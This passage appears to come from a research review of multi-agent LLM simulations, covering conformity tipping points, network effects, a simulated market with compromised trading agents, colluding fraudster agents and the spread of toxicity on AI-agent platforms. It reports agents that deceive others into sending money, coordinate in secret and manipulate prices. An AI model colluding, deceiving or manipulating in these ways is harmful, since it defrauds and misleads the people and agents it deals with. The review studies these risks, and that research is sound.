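The share of agents needed to tip a group can differ greatly depending on the direction of change. In simulated groups running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents were enough to change the convention from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. A tipping share therefore means little without the model, the old position and the new one. Flint and colleagues also found that the stubborn agents could often leave before the switch was complete, because the group already had enough momentum to finish it.

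### The share of agents and the share of contacts

In all of these experiments, any agent could meet any other, or saw the whole group. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put 10,000 simulated agents on networks in which each agent was connected to only some of the others. In the most uneven network, half of the agents had four or five contacts, while the best-connected had up to 100. In a more even network, most agents had four or five contacts, and very few had many more than that.

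Passaro and colleagues placed the stubborn agents in the best-connected, random or least-connected positions. The tipping share was the smallest proportion of stubborn agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median across four models and eleven pairs of words. The last column is calculated from the number of contacts at each position, assuming that every connection is used equally often.

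| Network | Position of stubborn agents | Median tipping share | Their share of all contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Best-connected | 2.6% | 16% |
| Uneven | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Uneven | Least-connected | 34.9% | 17% |
| More even | Best-connected | 6.4% | 13% |
| More even | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| More even | Least-connected | 15.4% | 13% |

In the uneven network, the share of stubborn agents needed to tip the group varied more than tenfold, but the share of contacts needed hardly varied. A typical group seems to tip when ordinary agents meet a stubborn one often enough, whether because there are many stubborn agents or because a few are very active. This pattern is in the medians, and individual models and words could differ.

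De Marzo and colleagues make a similar point about their groups, where agents react to the opinions they see rather than to the group's true make-up. If each stubborn agent's opinion appeared twice in the lists, the tipping share in the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1 would fall from 22% to about 12%. The harmful share α is therefore a good guide to whether a group will tip only if all agents' opinions appear equally often.

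Networks also changed the tipping share when the stubborn agents were placed at random. Overturning the stronger convention among Phi-4 agents required a median of 29% stubborn agents when anyone could meet anyone, but only 13% when each agent had four contacts. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was higher in the network, at 31% compared with 24%. Tests in fully mixed groups can therefore make networked groups of some models look safer than they are.

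### From bare labels to harmful conduct

Choosing between two labels is very different from carrying out a harmful task. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no evidence to consider, no argument to answer and no memory of their own position. The other agents' opinions were almost the only information they had, so the experiment may overstate how much agents conform when they have other information. All nine models also had reasoning switched off, set to a minimum or unavailable. In the *MADBench* debates, which used questions with right answers, honest agents rarely gave up a correct answer.

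In the theory, a group with a strong enough leaning recovers when stubborn agents leave, as the renewable energy groups did. Models trained to refuse harmful requests may have such a leaning against them, but De Marzo and colleagues did not measure β and h for these requests, so nobody knows which side of the boundary they fall on.

They did check whether their results depended on the details of the set-up. The S-shaped curve appeared at three settings of the randomness in the models' answers, at five group sizes and with five wordings of the instructions. Some wordings changed β and h enough that a group might get stuck under one but not another. All five kept the list of opinions and the request to choose one, so these checks do not address the objection that real agents have more to consider than a list.

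The naming game partly answers it, because its agents have memories and something to gain. However, they gain by matching their partners, so they have a reason to conform that an agent checking facts would not. In an added check, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* let agents give short written reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that individual agents lacked, and these still grew stronger with group size. The researchers did not establish whether reversals survive in this version. They note that their "misalignment" is a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. In an announcement from City St George's, the University of London college where the study was led, first author Ariel Flint said there was no reason to think collusion or deception would be immune to size effects. This is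 a reason to test for both at several group sizes, but it doesn't show what those tests would find.

Tipping may also be less common when agents can hold a position with varying confidence. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked eight models with up to 9 billion parameters how likely a claim was to be true, and measured how their answers changed after they read another agent's estimate. Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Up to 10% of the agents stayed 95% confident in the claim regardless of the other agents' estimates.

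These stubborn agents moved the group's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points. Their main effect was to prevent agreement. With 10% stubborn agents, the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 100% to none for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91% to 26% for Gemma 2 9B. Part of this drop may come from the study's definition of consensus, a standard deviation below 12 points. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, a group with 10% of them fails the test whenever the others agree on a confidence below 55%.

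The 10% share of stubborn agents is below many of the tipping shares found in the tipping experiments, so the result does not directly contradict them. With β = 2 and no leaning, De Marzo and colleagues' formula would not predict a switch at 10% either. A test with 20 or 30% stubborn agents would show whether graded beliefs prevent tipping or only raise the share needed for it.

Dhayalkar found that the models' own drift affected the outcome much more than the stubborn agents did. For four of the eight models, groups usually became confident in false claims because small upward shifts in each exchange added up over many rounds. The wording of messages also mattered. With the same network and starting beliefs, groups running on Qwen2.5-3B ended with an average confidence of 30% when agents stated their estimates assertively and 61% when they hedged them.

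## When agents share a market: size and share varied together

In the conformity experiments, agents influenced one another only through the opinions or words they saw. Agents that trade in the same market also influence one another through prices. A false rumour may persuade some agents to buy, and the others may take the resulting price rise as evidence that the rumour is true.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market and varied both the group size and the share of compromised agents, so it can show what happens when either the number or the share of compromised agents is fixed. Most of the traders follow programmed rules, and in the main experiments at most ten in any group run on a language model.

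### Thirty days of messages and trades

Each simulation lasts 30 days. Each honest trader has one of five roles, such as risk-averse, value-oriented or trend-following. It also has its own portfolio and some imprecise private information, can read only a limited number of messages, and trusts some senders more than others. Some traders have more contacts than others, but the average is eight at every group size.

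In the main scenario, the compromised agents promote an asset they already hold and later sell it. Every day, traders receive messages and private information, write to their contacts and trade. Their trades change the price and the market's liquidity (its ability to absorb large trades without the price moving much). The traders see these changes before deciding what to do the next day.

Zhang and colleagues give each day a severity score,

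severity = min{ q / 0.55, max( d / 0.21, L / 0.85 ) },

where q measures how widely the harmful message has spread, d how distorted the price is and L how strained liquidity is. The group collapses if the score reaches 1 on any day, which requires both wide spread and serious trouble in the market. With q = 0.44, d = 0.30 and no strain on liquidity, for example, severity is only 0.8, even though the price is badly distorted. The researchers chose the three cutoffs for this simulator, not to match any real market.

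### A smaller share but a larger number

The main series has twelve runs for each combination of size and share. At every size, collapse was rare when a small share of traders was compromised, then became common as that share rose through a narrow range. At the four sizes where Zhang and colleagues could measure this range, increasing the share by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points raised the collapse rate from 10% to 90%. They define the collapse boundary, α_c, as the share at which half of the runs collapse.

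| Group size | Collapse boundary α_c | Harmful count at the boundary | Ten compromised agents | A 3% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 10%, above | 3 agents, below |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 5%, above | 6 agents, below |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 | 3.3%, below | 9 agents, below |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 | 2%, below | 15 agents, below |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 | 1%, below | 30 agents, on the boundary |
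| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 | 0.5%, below | 60 agents, above |

Ten compromised agents make up 10% of a group of 100, about twice the boundary, so that group would usually collapse. In a group of 2,000 they make up 0.5%, and the group would usually survive. With a share of 3%, the outcomes are reversed, because three compromised agents are too few to make a group of 100 collapse, while 60 are more than enough in a group of 2,000. (Zhang and colleagues tested no share above 2.2% in groups of 2,000, but half of the runs already collapsed at that share.) An experimenter who compared only the two groups with ten compromised agents would report toxicity disappearance, and one who compared only the two groups with a 3% share would report toxicity amplification.

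Zhang and colleagues summarise the trend as

α_c ∝ N^(−ν), and therefore K_c ∝ N^(1−ν),

where K_c is the harmful count at the boundary. If ν were 0, collapse would take the same share of compromised agents at every size, as in De Marzo and colleagues' tipping formula. If ν were 1, it would take the same number. The estimate is ν = 0.222, so doubling the group lowers the required share by about 14% and raises the required number by about 71%.

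The reproduction number could explain either extreme. If it is above 1, the compromised agents only have to start an outbreak, so a fixed number of them may be enough. If it is below 1, they have to keep renewing the outbreak, which takes a fixed share of the group. The 30-day limit makes the two cases harder to distinguish, because even a self-sustaining outbreak needs more starters to reach most of a larger group in time. A value of 0.222 is therefore not enough to tell which process is at work.

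### How firm the trend is

The downward trend is better supported than its exact rate. The boundaries at 1,000 and 2,000 agents equal the highest shares tested at those sizes, so six of the twelve runs must have collapsed at each. If one fewer run had collapsed at 2,000 agents, that size would have no estimate, and the other five sizes alone give ν = 0.176. Zhang and colleagues repeated the series three times with six runs per setting. In all three repeats, fewer than half of the groups of 2,000 collapsed even at a 2.2% share, so the boundary there may be higher than the main series suggests.

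The 95% interval for ν in the main series is 0.15 to 0.28. In the three repeats, which can only use sizes up to 1,000 agents, the estimates range from 0.16 to 0.19 and every interval includes zero. The boundary still fell in each repeat, from about 5% at 100 agents to about 3% at 1,000.

For comparison, the researchers ran a much simpler threshold model without a market and reported ν = 0.692. However, at every size, the boundary they give for this model is exactly half the lowest non-zero share they tested. Their method would produce this result if the model never collapsed without compromised agents and always collapsed at that share. The 0.692 therefore reflects which shares they tested and is not evidence that the simpler model has the same trend.

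We can learn little about language models from the size trend, because few agents run on one, and those agents use it only to choose broad settings, such as how much risk to take or how strongly to promote the asset. One of the three repeats used no language models, and its boundary still fell from 4.75% to 3.0% between 100 and 1,000 agents, almost exactly as in the others. Zhang and colleagues also tried five other language models, and three of them gave identical boundaries at both sizes tested. This agreement is not impressive, because those models ran at most five traders in groups of 100 and nine in groups of 1,000.

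The kind of scheme mattered more than group size. When accounts with a wide reach promoted the asset, groups went from rarely collapsing to usually collapsing as the harmful share rose from 0.3% to 1%. When compromised traders placed misleading orders, the same change occurred between 10% and 15%. When they faked trading volume, no group collapsed at any share up to 12%, and severity never exceeded 0.083. The researchers tested these three schemes only at 300 and 1,000 agents and defined collapse differently for some of them. A boundary of 2 to 5% therefore applies to one scheme in one simulated market.

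### One formula for both outcomes

Zhang and colleagues also ran a fixed-number experiment, with 1, 3, 5, 8 or 12 compromised agents at each of the six sizes. To see what happens before a group collapses, they fitted the severity R in settings where fewer than half of the runs collapsed:

R ∝ N^(−0.894) · K^(1.683).

If the group doubles and the number of compromised agents stays the same, severity falls by 46%. If that number doubles and the group stays the same size, severity more than triples. To see what happens when the share is fixed, replace K with αN:

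R ∝ α^(1.683) · N^(0.789).

When the share of compromised agents is fixed, severity rises by 73% each time the group doubles. In the same market, harm fades as the group grows if the number of compromised agents is fixed instead. This is because severity increases with the number of compromised agents (K) more strongly than it decreases with group size (N). If the two effects were equally strong, severity would depend only on the share.

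The formula overstates how much larger groups amplify harm. At constant severity, its boundary falls as N^(−0.469), about twice as steeply as the measured trend. When Zhang and colleagues left out the largest group size and predicted its boundary from the other five sizes, they got 1.1% instead of the observed 2.2%.

The researchers then reran part of the experiment with rule-following traders only. They kept the market's total liquidity fixed, increased it with the square root of group size, or increased it in proportion to group size. With a fixed number of compromised agents, severity fell at a similar rate as groups grew in all three cases, with exponents between −0.76 and −0.82. Market depth alone therefore does not explain why larger groups are safer from a fixed number of compromised agents.

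In these reruns, severity rose only slightly faster than in proportion to K. The implied boundary falls as N^(−0.21) to N^(−0.27), close to the main estimate. At a fixed share, severity then rises by 16 to 22% each time N doubles, rather than by 73%. Severity still rises with group size, but how much it rises depends heavily on which runs are included in the fit.

### Reach against conformity

Zhang and colleagues changed how the traders interacted in groups of 300 and 1,000. Doubling the average number of contacts lowered the collapse boundary by 1.7 percentage points, about half of its usual level at those sizes. Changing only conformity raised it by 0.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. Changes to how many messages traders could process, or how consistently they acted on evidence, also had no clear effect. Increasing all four properties together lowered the boundary by 1.8 points,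 hardly more than the extra contacts did alone.

Stronger conformity made individual traders more responsive to messages, but the harmful message did not reach many more of them. Responsiveness was scored from 0 to 1 by how far messages, rather than private information, accounted for a trader's actions. Stronger conformity raised this score by 0.18 on average, while the extra contacts barely changed it.

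In De Marzo and colleagues' theory, by contrast, conformity decides whether a group can get stuck on a position it leans against. Their agents see everybody's opinion at every step, so network reach is at its maximum. Zhang and colleagues' traders hear only from their contacts and cannot conform to a message that has not reached them. Most of their contacts are also honest, so stronger conformity can discourage harmful behaviour as well as encourage it, just as it raises the tipping share in De Marzo and colleagues' groups.

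The two studies also differ in that one measures which of two opinions a group settles on and whether it stays there, while the other measures whether a message spreads widely within 30 days. Conformity might still determine how long traders keep believing the message, which the collapse score does not measure.

Reach and conformity are also partly linked, because an agent's response can depend on how many contacts it has. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on a small Mistral model whether to share a political post, given how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28 to 34% of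 them had, while agents with 152 contacts needed only 8 to 12%. Extra connections can therefore both carry a message to more agents and make each agent easier to persuade.

However, more connections do not always make a group more fragile. In Baumann and Starnini's networks of 1,000 agents, three of the four posts needed fewer initial sharers to reach half the group when agents had five contacts on average instead of two. The fourth, a post supporting gun ownership, needed about 3% of agents to share it initially with two contacts and 6% with five. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared this post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. If one sharing contact is usually enough, adding contacts who have not shared may mainly make an agent less likely to share.

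*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) also reports that false claims took longest to finish spreading in fully connected groups. With Qwen models, this took an average of 5.1 rounds in those groups and 3.7 in groups with two communities. The study suggests that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which may delay acceptance.

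Part of the reach effect in the simulated market may come from messages spreading faster. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, groups running on the model QwQ took up to 12 times as long to agree on a word when each agent had four contacts as when any agent could meet any other. With sixteen contacts, they took at most 1.8 times as long. If extra contacts also help a harmful message spread faster, more groups will collapse before day 30, including some that would have collapsed later anyway. Running the market simulation past day 30 would show how much of the 1.7-point shift remains.

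### When prices carry the harm

Zhang and colleagues tested whether price feedback contributes to collapse by showing traders the prices from a matching market without the manipulation. The traders' actual trades still determined the outcome. The boundary stayed at 4.3% with 300 agents and fell only from 2.75% to 2.67% with 1,000. When the researchers instead stopped harmful messages after their first hand-off, the collapse rate stayed below 50% at every share they tested.

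The definition of collapse helps explain this. The boundary was the same when the researchers counted only the spread of the message and ignored prices and liquidity, so spread was the condition that decided whether a group collapsed. Traders' reactions to prices could have worsened the market's losses without moving the boundary.

Prices can have a much larger effect when agents respond to them directly. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, measured how often three language models bought or sold in different market conditions, then simulated up to 800 traders that bought and sold at the same rates. The traders exchanged no messages, and none were compromised. When an outside shock lowered the price by 9.2%, 400 traders based on DeepSeek V4 Flash deepened the fall to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. They tended to sell after a large fall if their own holdings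 had lost value, which pushed the price down further. Traders based on GPT-5.6 Luna did not react to price changes alone and left the size of the crash unchanged.

Wang and Saxena also gave the traders a false headline about an investigation into the company. The market then crashed (fell by at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek traders, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300. Deeper markets took more traders to crash. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, 200 traders per unit of depth caused a crash in at most 24% of runs, and 300 per unit did so in at least 96%. Adding misled traders to a market of fixed depth therefore makes a crash more likely, but the effect of size largely disappears if the market deepens in step with the number of traders.

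These crashes depend on many traders selling everything at nearly the same time. When each trader decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 traders crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, varied the share of language-model traders from 0 to 100%, with the rest trading at random. In this market, the price moves with the average order, not the total:

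P_t = P_(t−1) + δ · (buy orders − sell orders) / N,

where δ sets how strongly orders move the price. Enlarging the market with the same mix of traders would therefore not make their average order any more powerful, so the share matters and the number mostly does not.

With accurate information, prices tracked the asset's true value more closely as the share of language-model traders rose. The effect reversed when all of these traders read commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued. If we count the misinformed traders as compromised, their share of the market is the share of compromised agents. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

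The traders all read the same commentary, so they shared errors without needing to persuade one another. Shared errors do not cancel out in a larger group. Similarly, Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging any number of models would still leave about half of the variance in a single model's errors. They did not vary the number of traders in the market.

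### Colluding fraudsters

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also compare number and share in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, which simulates fraud on a social network. They told some agents to deceive others into sending them money. These fraudsters could post in public, chat privately with possible victims and coordinate in secret. The main measure is the percentage of honest agents defrauded by the end of the simulation.

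Ren and colleagues varied the harmful share in one series and kept it fixed in another. DeepSeek-V3 ran the fraudsters and Qwen-2.5-32B ran the honest agents. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Series | Fraudsters | Honest agents | Harmful share α | Honest agents defrauded | Number defrauded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 12.0% | 12 |
| Fixed number | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 7.5% | 15 |
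| Fixed number | 10 | 500 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 7 |
| Fixed share | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 18.0% | 18 |
| Fixed share | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 16.5% | 165 |

With ten fraudsters, the percentage of honest agents defrauded fell as their number grew. The number of victims rose slightly when honest agents increased from 100 to 200, so the lower percentage probably means only that ten fraudsters have limited time, like the lone attacker in Men and colleagues' town. With 500 honest agents, the number of victims also fell, and the proportion of private chats that ended in fraud dropped from 45% to 21%, which limited time does not obviously explain.

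When the share of fraudsters was fixed, harm spread more slowly in the larger group but reached nearly the same percentage of honest agents. Halfway through, fraudsters had deceived 13.0% of honest agents in the smaller group and 7.4% in the larger one. By the end, the gap was 1.5 points, which is too small to mean much because apparently similar groups of 110 agents ended at 11, 12, 15 and 18% in different parts of the study. These results show no sign of the amplification at a fixed share that appeared in the simulated market.

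More contacts did not produce amplification either. Ren and colleagues linked each pair of agents with a probability of 0.1, so if they kept this rule in the larger group, agents there had about 110 contacts instead of 11. A recommendation system chose which posts agents saw, so more contacts may not have widened each post's reach. The outcomes also differ, because a count of individual victims can rise gradually, whereas a small increase in spread can push the market's collapse score past its cutoff.

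Coordination made a large difference even when group size and the share of fraudsters were fixed. With DeepSeek-R1 running the fraudsters, 41% of honest agents lost money when the fraudsters could share information privately, compared with 17% when they could not. The honest agents' model also mattered. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of honest agents when those agents ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, and 1% when they ran on DeepSeek-V3.

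Honest agents can also use their connections to warn others about fraud. When Ren and colleagues encouraged all of them to do this, the percentage defrauded fell from 15% to 2%. Encouraging only half of them worked almost as well.

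## Hostile language between agents

A fraudster or a market manipulator has good reason to write politely. Openly hostile language, or toxicity in the everyday sense, can spread even if no agent believes anything false, because an agent can copy another's tone without accepting its claims.

An agent may answer an insult with another insult. It may also match the tone of a whole thread, since language models tend to continue text in the style they have just read. Some agents have instructions that assign them a hostile persona, or character, from the start. Where agents keep a summary instead of the full conversation, the summary may prolong a quarrel even if it no longer includes the insults.

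Most language models have training that works against hostile language. They tend to be polite, refuse some requests to write abuse and reply calmly to angry messages. In Perez and colleagues' chains of rewritings, rude language almost disappeared. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), agents continued real Reddit discussions, and their comments were much less toxic than people's, whether or not the agents had personas based on real users. Discussions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were less toxic still.

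### What makes a polite model hostile

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built agents to imitate 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. When the agents knew only a person's political leaning, few of their replies were toxic, compared with about 5% of the real people's replies. Giving each agent the person's profile and 30 past tweets made toxic replies more common, and agents running on Google's models wrote them more often than the real people did.

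These agents copied and often exaggerated the toxicity of the tweets they had seen. The researchers ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets shown to the agent. Faithful imitations would rank in the upper half about half the time, but replies from nearly all the models ranked there more often. Many replies from Google's smaller model were at least as toxic as the worst of the 30 tweets. A thread full of angry messages might affect the next agent in the same way, but each agent in this study wrote single replies, and its examples came from the person it was imitating, not from other agents.

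*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated forum modelled on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The agents were assigned different levels of toxicity, and those with higher levels wrote more toxic messages. Comments in the simulation were 1.39 times as toxic as opening posts. On Voat, opening posts were milder and replies more toxic than in the simulation. The simulated agents' hostility seems to have come more from their assigned traits than from arguing with each other.

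In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) told two agents to convince each other and, in some debates, told one of them, chosen at random, to be hostile. Because the choice was random, consistent differences between the debates must come from the hostile instructions. Debates took an average of 9.4 arguments when both agents were civil, 11.3 when one was sarcastic and 11.75 when one was condescending and rude. The polite agents tended to restate their arguments and calm things down, which took time. The model, Llama 3.1 405B, refused to be openly abusive so often that there were too few such debates to analyse.

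*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) repeated the test with two other models, GPT-OSS 120B and Mistral 24B, which refused much less and produced nearly all the abusive debates requested. Heavy abuse lengthened debates by 74% with GPT-OSS and 143% with Mistral. Hostile agents won about 61% of debates with Llama, 63% with GPT-OSS and 75% with Mistral. They may have won by conceding less readily rather than by being more persuasive.

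### Toxic posts and toxic replies on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, launched in 2023, is a social platform where every account is an AI agent. A person writes a description of an agent's character, and the agent then posts, comments and follows others on its own. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, January 2026) reports an audit of about 8 million English posts and comments from the platform.

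The researchers could not see which posts each agent had read. They first assumed that agents read everything from the accounts they follow, but this did not match the agents' likes and comments. They therefore counted an agent as exposed only to the posts it commented on, so the audit does not record hostile posts that an agent read and ignored.

The audit counted a post or comment as toxic if an automatic classifier placed it in the most toxic tenth of all content. A fixed cutoff gave the same findings. The audit's best evidence that agents respond to toxicity with toxicity is that most of the toxic comments were replies to toxic posts. If toxic posts make up about a tenth of the posts that agents answer, chance alone would put only about a tenth of the toxic comments under them. A substantial number of toxic comments were still replies to harmless posts.

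The correlations that Coppolillo and colleagues report are weaker evidence. For each agent, the researchers counted the toxic and non-toxic posts it had answered and the toxic and non-toxic comments it had written. The table shows how strongly these counts rise together.

| | Toxic posts answered | Non-toxic posts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments written | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| Non-toxic comments written | 0.957 | 0.977 |

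An agent that comments a lot has high counts of everything, which is enough to produce correlations like these. The number of toxic comments correlates almost equally with both kinds of post.

The audit also found that the cumulative probability of a toxic comment rose with the number of posts an agent had answered, and was close to 100% by 150 posts. This rise alone doesn't show that exposure has an effect, because a cumulative probability rises anyway as an agent writes more comments. If every comment had a 3% chance of being toxic, an agent would have a 78% chance of writing at least one toxic comment in 50, and a 99% chance in 150. Better evidence of an effect is that the probability was significantly higher after toxic posts than after the same number of non-toxic ones. Whether the posts were moderately or highly toxic made no clear difference.

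The number of toxic posts an agent had answered predicted with 87% accuracy whether it ever wrote a toxic comment. Always guessing "yes" would have been right for 61% of agents. The number of toxic posts answered partly reflects how much an agent comments.

Coppolillo and colleagues also looked for agents that were hostile without provocation. They calculated two rates for each agent:

- **Induced rate:** the share of the toxic posts it answered that received a toxic comment.
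- **Spontaneous rate:** the share of its toxic comments that were replies to non-toxic posts.

The two rates had a correlation of −0.81. The researchers conclude that some agents mostly react to hostility, while others produce it on their own. However, part of this correlation comes from how the two rates are defined. For example, an agent may have answered both kinds of post but written only one toxic comment. If that comment was a reply to a toxic post, the agent's spontaneous rate is zero and its induced rate is above zero. If it was a reply to a harmless post, the spontaneous rate is 100% and the induced rate is zero.

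Many agents became toxic without being instructed to. The researchers used another language model to check the descriptions of agents that had written toxic comments under both toxic and non-toxic posts. About 68% of these agents had descriptions with no instruction to produce toxic content. This is a share of agents, not comments, so it doesn't show how much of the platform's toxicity was unprompted. The check covered things like hate speech, sexual content and conspiracy theories, so it may have missed descriptions of characters who were just rude.

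The link between toxic posts and toxic comments could have causes other than contagion. An agent with a hostile character may choose to comment on hostile threads, or the subject of a thread may provoke hostility in both the post and the replies. Nobody assigned posts to agents at random, so the audit cannot separate these explanations. Most of the content came from two models that are now old, Nous-Capybara (48%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (35%).

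### Many mildly hostile accounts, or a few very hostile ones

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (February 2026), Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on the same platform. They found that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once. This percentage is not comparable with the one from the January audit because they used a different classifier and cutoff. Most toxic posts came from the many moderately toxic accounts rather than a few extreme ones, so removing the worst accounts would leave most of the hostility in place.

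Toxic agents on Chirper.ai were only slightly more likely than chance to follow one another. Hashemi and Macy measured this with a coefficient that is 0 if agents follow others regardless of toxicity and 1 if they follow only agents of similar toxicity. It was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When the comparison was limited to agents with at least four toxic posts and agents with none, the coefficient rose to 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 for people. Hostile agents on Chirper.ai are therefore less isolated than hostile people, so their posts can reach more civil agents, but they also see more civil posts.

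The similarity between connected agents' posts also grew about sixfold over a year, even for agents that had started without a description. This is consistent with agents copying one another, but Hashemi and Macy measured the similarity of content in general, not of hostile language. They call their study descriptive, not causal.

About 80% of the toxic agents got slightly more views, likes and comments on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones, but the other 20% got far more on their toxic posts. When Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents whether they would reshare one of their old toxic posts, agents that first had to consider the harm it might do were 43% less willing. The researchers did not test whether this also reduced toxicity in the agents' later posts.

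Toxicity was more concentrated on Moltbook. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) classified 2.5 million posts and comments from January to March 2026. They labelled 3.1% as toxic (harassment, insults, hate speech or demeaning language) and another 24.5% as manipulative or malicious, which includes scams. Ten of the 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of the items in these three categories combined. A tiny share of agents can therefore produce a large share of the harmful messages. The ten accounts received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

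Agents on Moltbook may often respond to toxic posts with toxic comments. Of the toxic comments there, 29.8% were replies to toxic posts, which is roughly ten times what chance would produce if about 3% of posts are toxic. Differences between broad topics, such as politics and technology, would raise the figure expected by chance only to about 5%. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, consider 29.8% low and suggest that toxicity often comes from the commenter and not from the post. The labelling method could also account for part of the excess over chance, because it labels a text by its similarity to known examples and may count a polite comment as toxic if it restates a hostile post.

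Long quarrels were rare on Moltbook because most conversations were short, which left little chance for one insult to lead to another. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) used a narrower definition of toxicity for 228,684 Moltbook posts, counting only overt harassment and hostility towards people's identity. Rates from the two studies would therefore not be comparable.

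### Summaries that keep a quarrel going

On the platforms, hostile agents may join threads that are already hostile. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* avoids this problem by comparing pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the first responder is hostile or constructive. The main tests used 200 pairs, each starting from a political post on Reddit, with GPT-4o mini as the model.

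In some of these tests, each agent saw only the previous message and a running summary of up to 80 words. The classifier scored all the summaries below 0.5, the usual cutoff for toxic text. Summaries of hostile conversations averaged 0.085, and those of constructive ones 0.0007. Yet the messages that followed the summaries averaged 0.141 in the hostile version and 0.001 in the constructive one. A summary that only describes a discussion as heated isn't toxic in itself, but it can lead the next agent to join in the hostility.

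The table separates the possible routes and shows the effect of several remedies. The average effect is the difference in toxicity between the two versions, excluding the first responder's own messages. The hidden gap is the difference in toxicity between the versions among messages that followed a summary scoring below 0.5.

| What each later agent read | Remedy | Average effect | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
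| Whole conversation | None | 0.268 | – |
| Previous message | None | 0.166 | – |
| Summary | None | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Summary and previous message | None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Summary and previous message | Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Summary and previous message | Keep toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Summary and previous message | Remove toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
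| Summary and previous message | Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Agents that read the hostile messages directly were affected most. The summary alone had some effect, but the size of that effect is unclear. Every summary scored below 0.5, so the average effect and the hidden gap should cover nearly the same messages, yet one is eight times the other. The summary instructions asked for the tone of the discussion as well as its key points, so a summary limited to the key points might carry less hostility.

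The study recommends cleaning messages before summarising them, because cleaning a finished summary is too late. Both remedies that did this nearly eliminated the effect, but they also cleaned the previous message, which the next agent read directly. Keeping toxic messages out of the summary but leaving them in the conversation hardly reduced the hidden gap. The two remedies may therefore have worked mainly because the next agent never saw the insult.

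The average effect fell from 0.168 to 0.024 with the first remedy, which is hard to explain. This remedy rewrites a summary only if it scores above 0.5, and no summary scored that high without a remedy, so it should have had nothing to rewrite.

Filtering worked less well on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without a remedy, the average effect was 0.130 and the hidden gap only 0.015. Replacing toxic messages with a neutral placeholder before storing them had almost eliminated the effect on GPT-4o mini, but on Llama a filter that did the same reduced the average effect only to 0.061 and left the hidden gap almost unchanged. Training the model to prefer its calmer replies, even in a hostile conversation, also reduced the average effect to about 0.061. Combining this training with cleaning both messages and summaries reduced it to 0.006.

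### Changing the amount of hostility

Users create the agents on Chirper.ai and Moltbook, and researchers don't set the share of hostile ones, so neither platform shows what would happen if more of the agents were hostile. A few simulations vary the amount of hostility, but none keeps the hostile share fixed while the group grows.

The memory study also tested conversations of different shapes, in which every agent could read all the earlier messages. One hostile message raised the average toxicity of later messages by 0.268 in a chain of four messages, 0.107 in a branching conversation of 40 and 0.025 in a wider one of 31. The smaller increases don't necessarily mean that toxicity disappeared, because an average can fall just because it covers more messages. Multiplying each increase by the number of later messages gives a total of about 0.8 in the chain, 4 in the 40-message conversation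 and 0.8 in the wider one. A larger conversation may therefore contain as much extra hostility as a short one, or more, spread among a larger number of civil messages.

When the hostile agent replied several times instead of once, the average effect rose from 0.107 to 0.225 in the 40-message conversation and from 0.025 to 0.060 in the wider one. The estimates are imprecise, particularly for the 40-message conversation, where the effect of a single hostile message could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.22.

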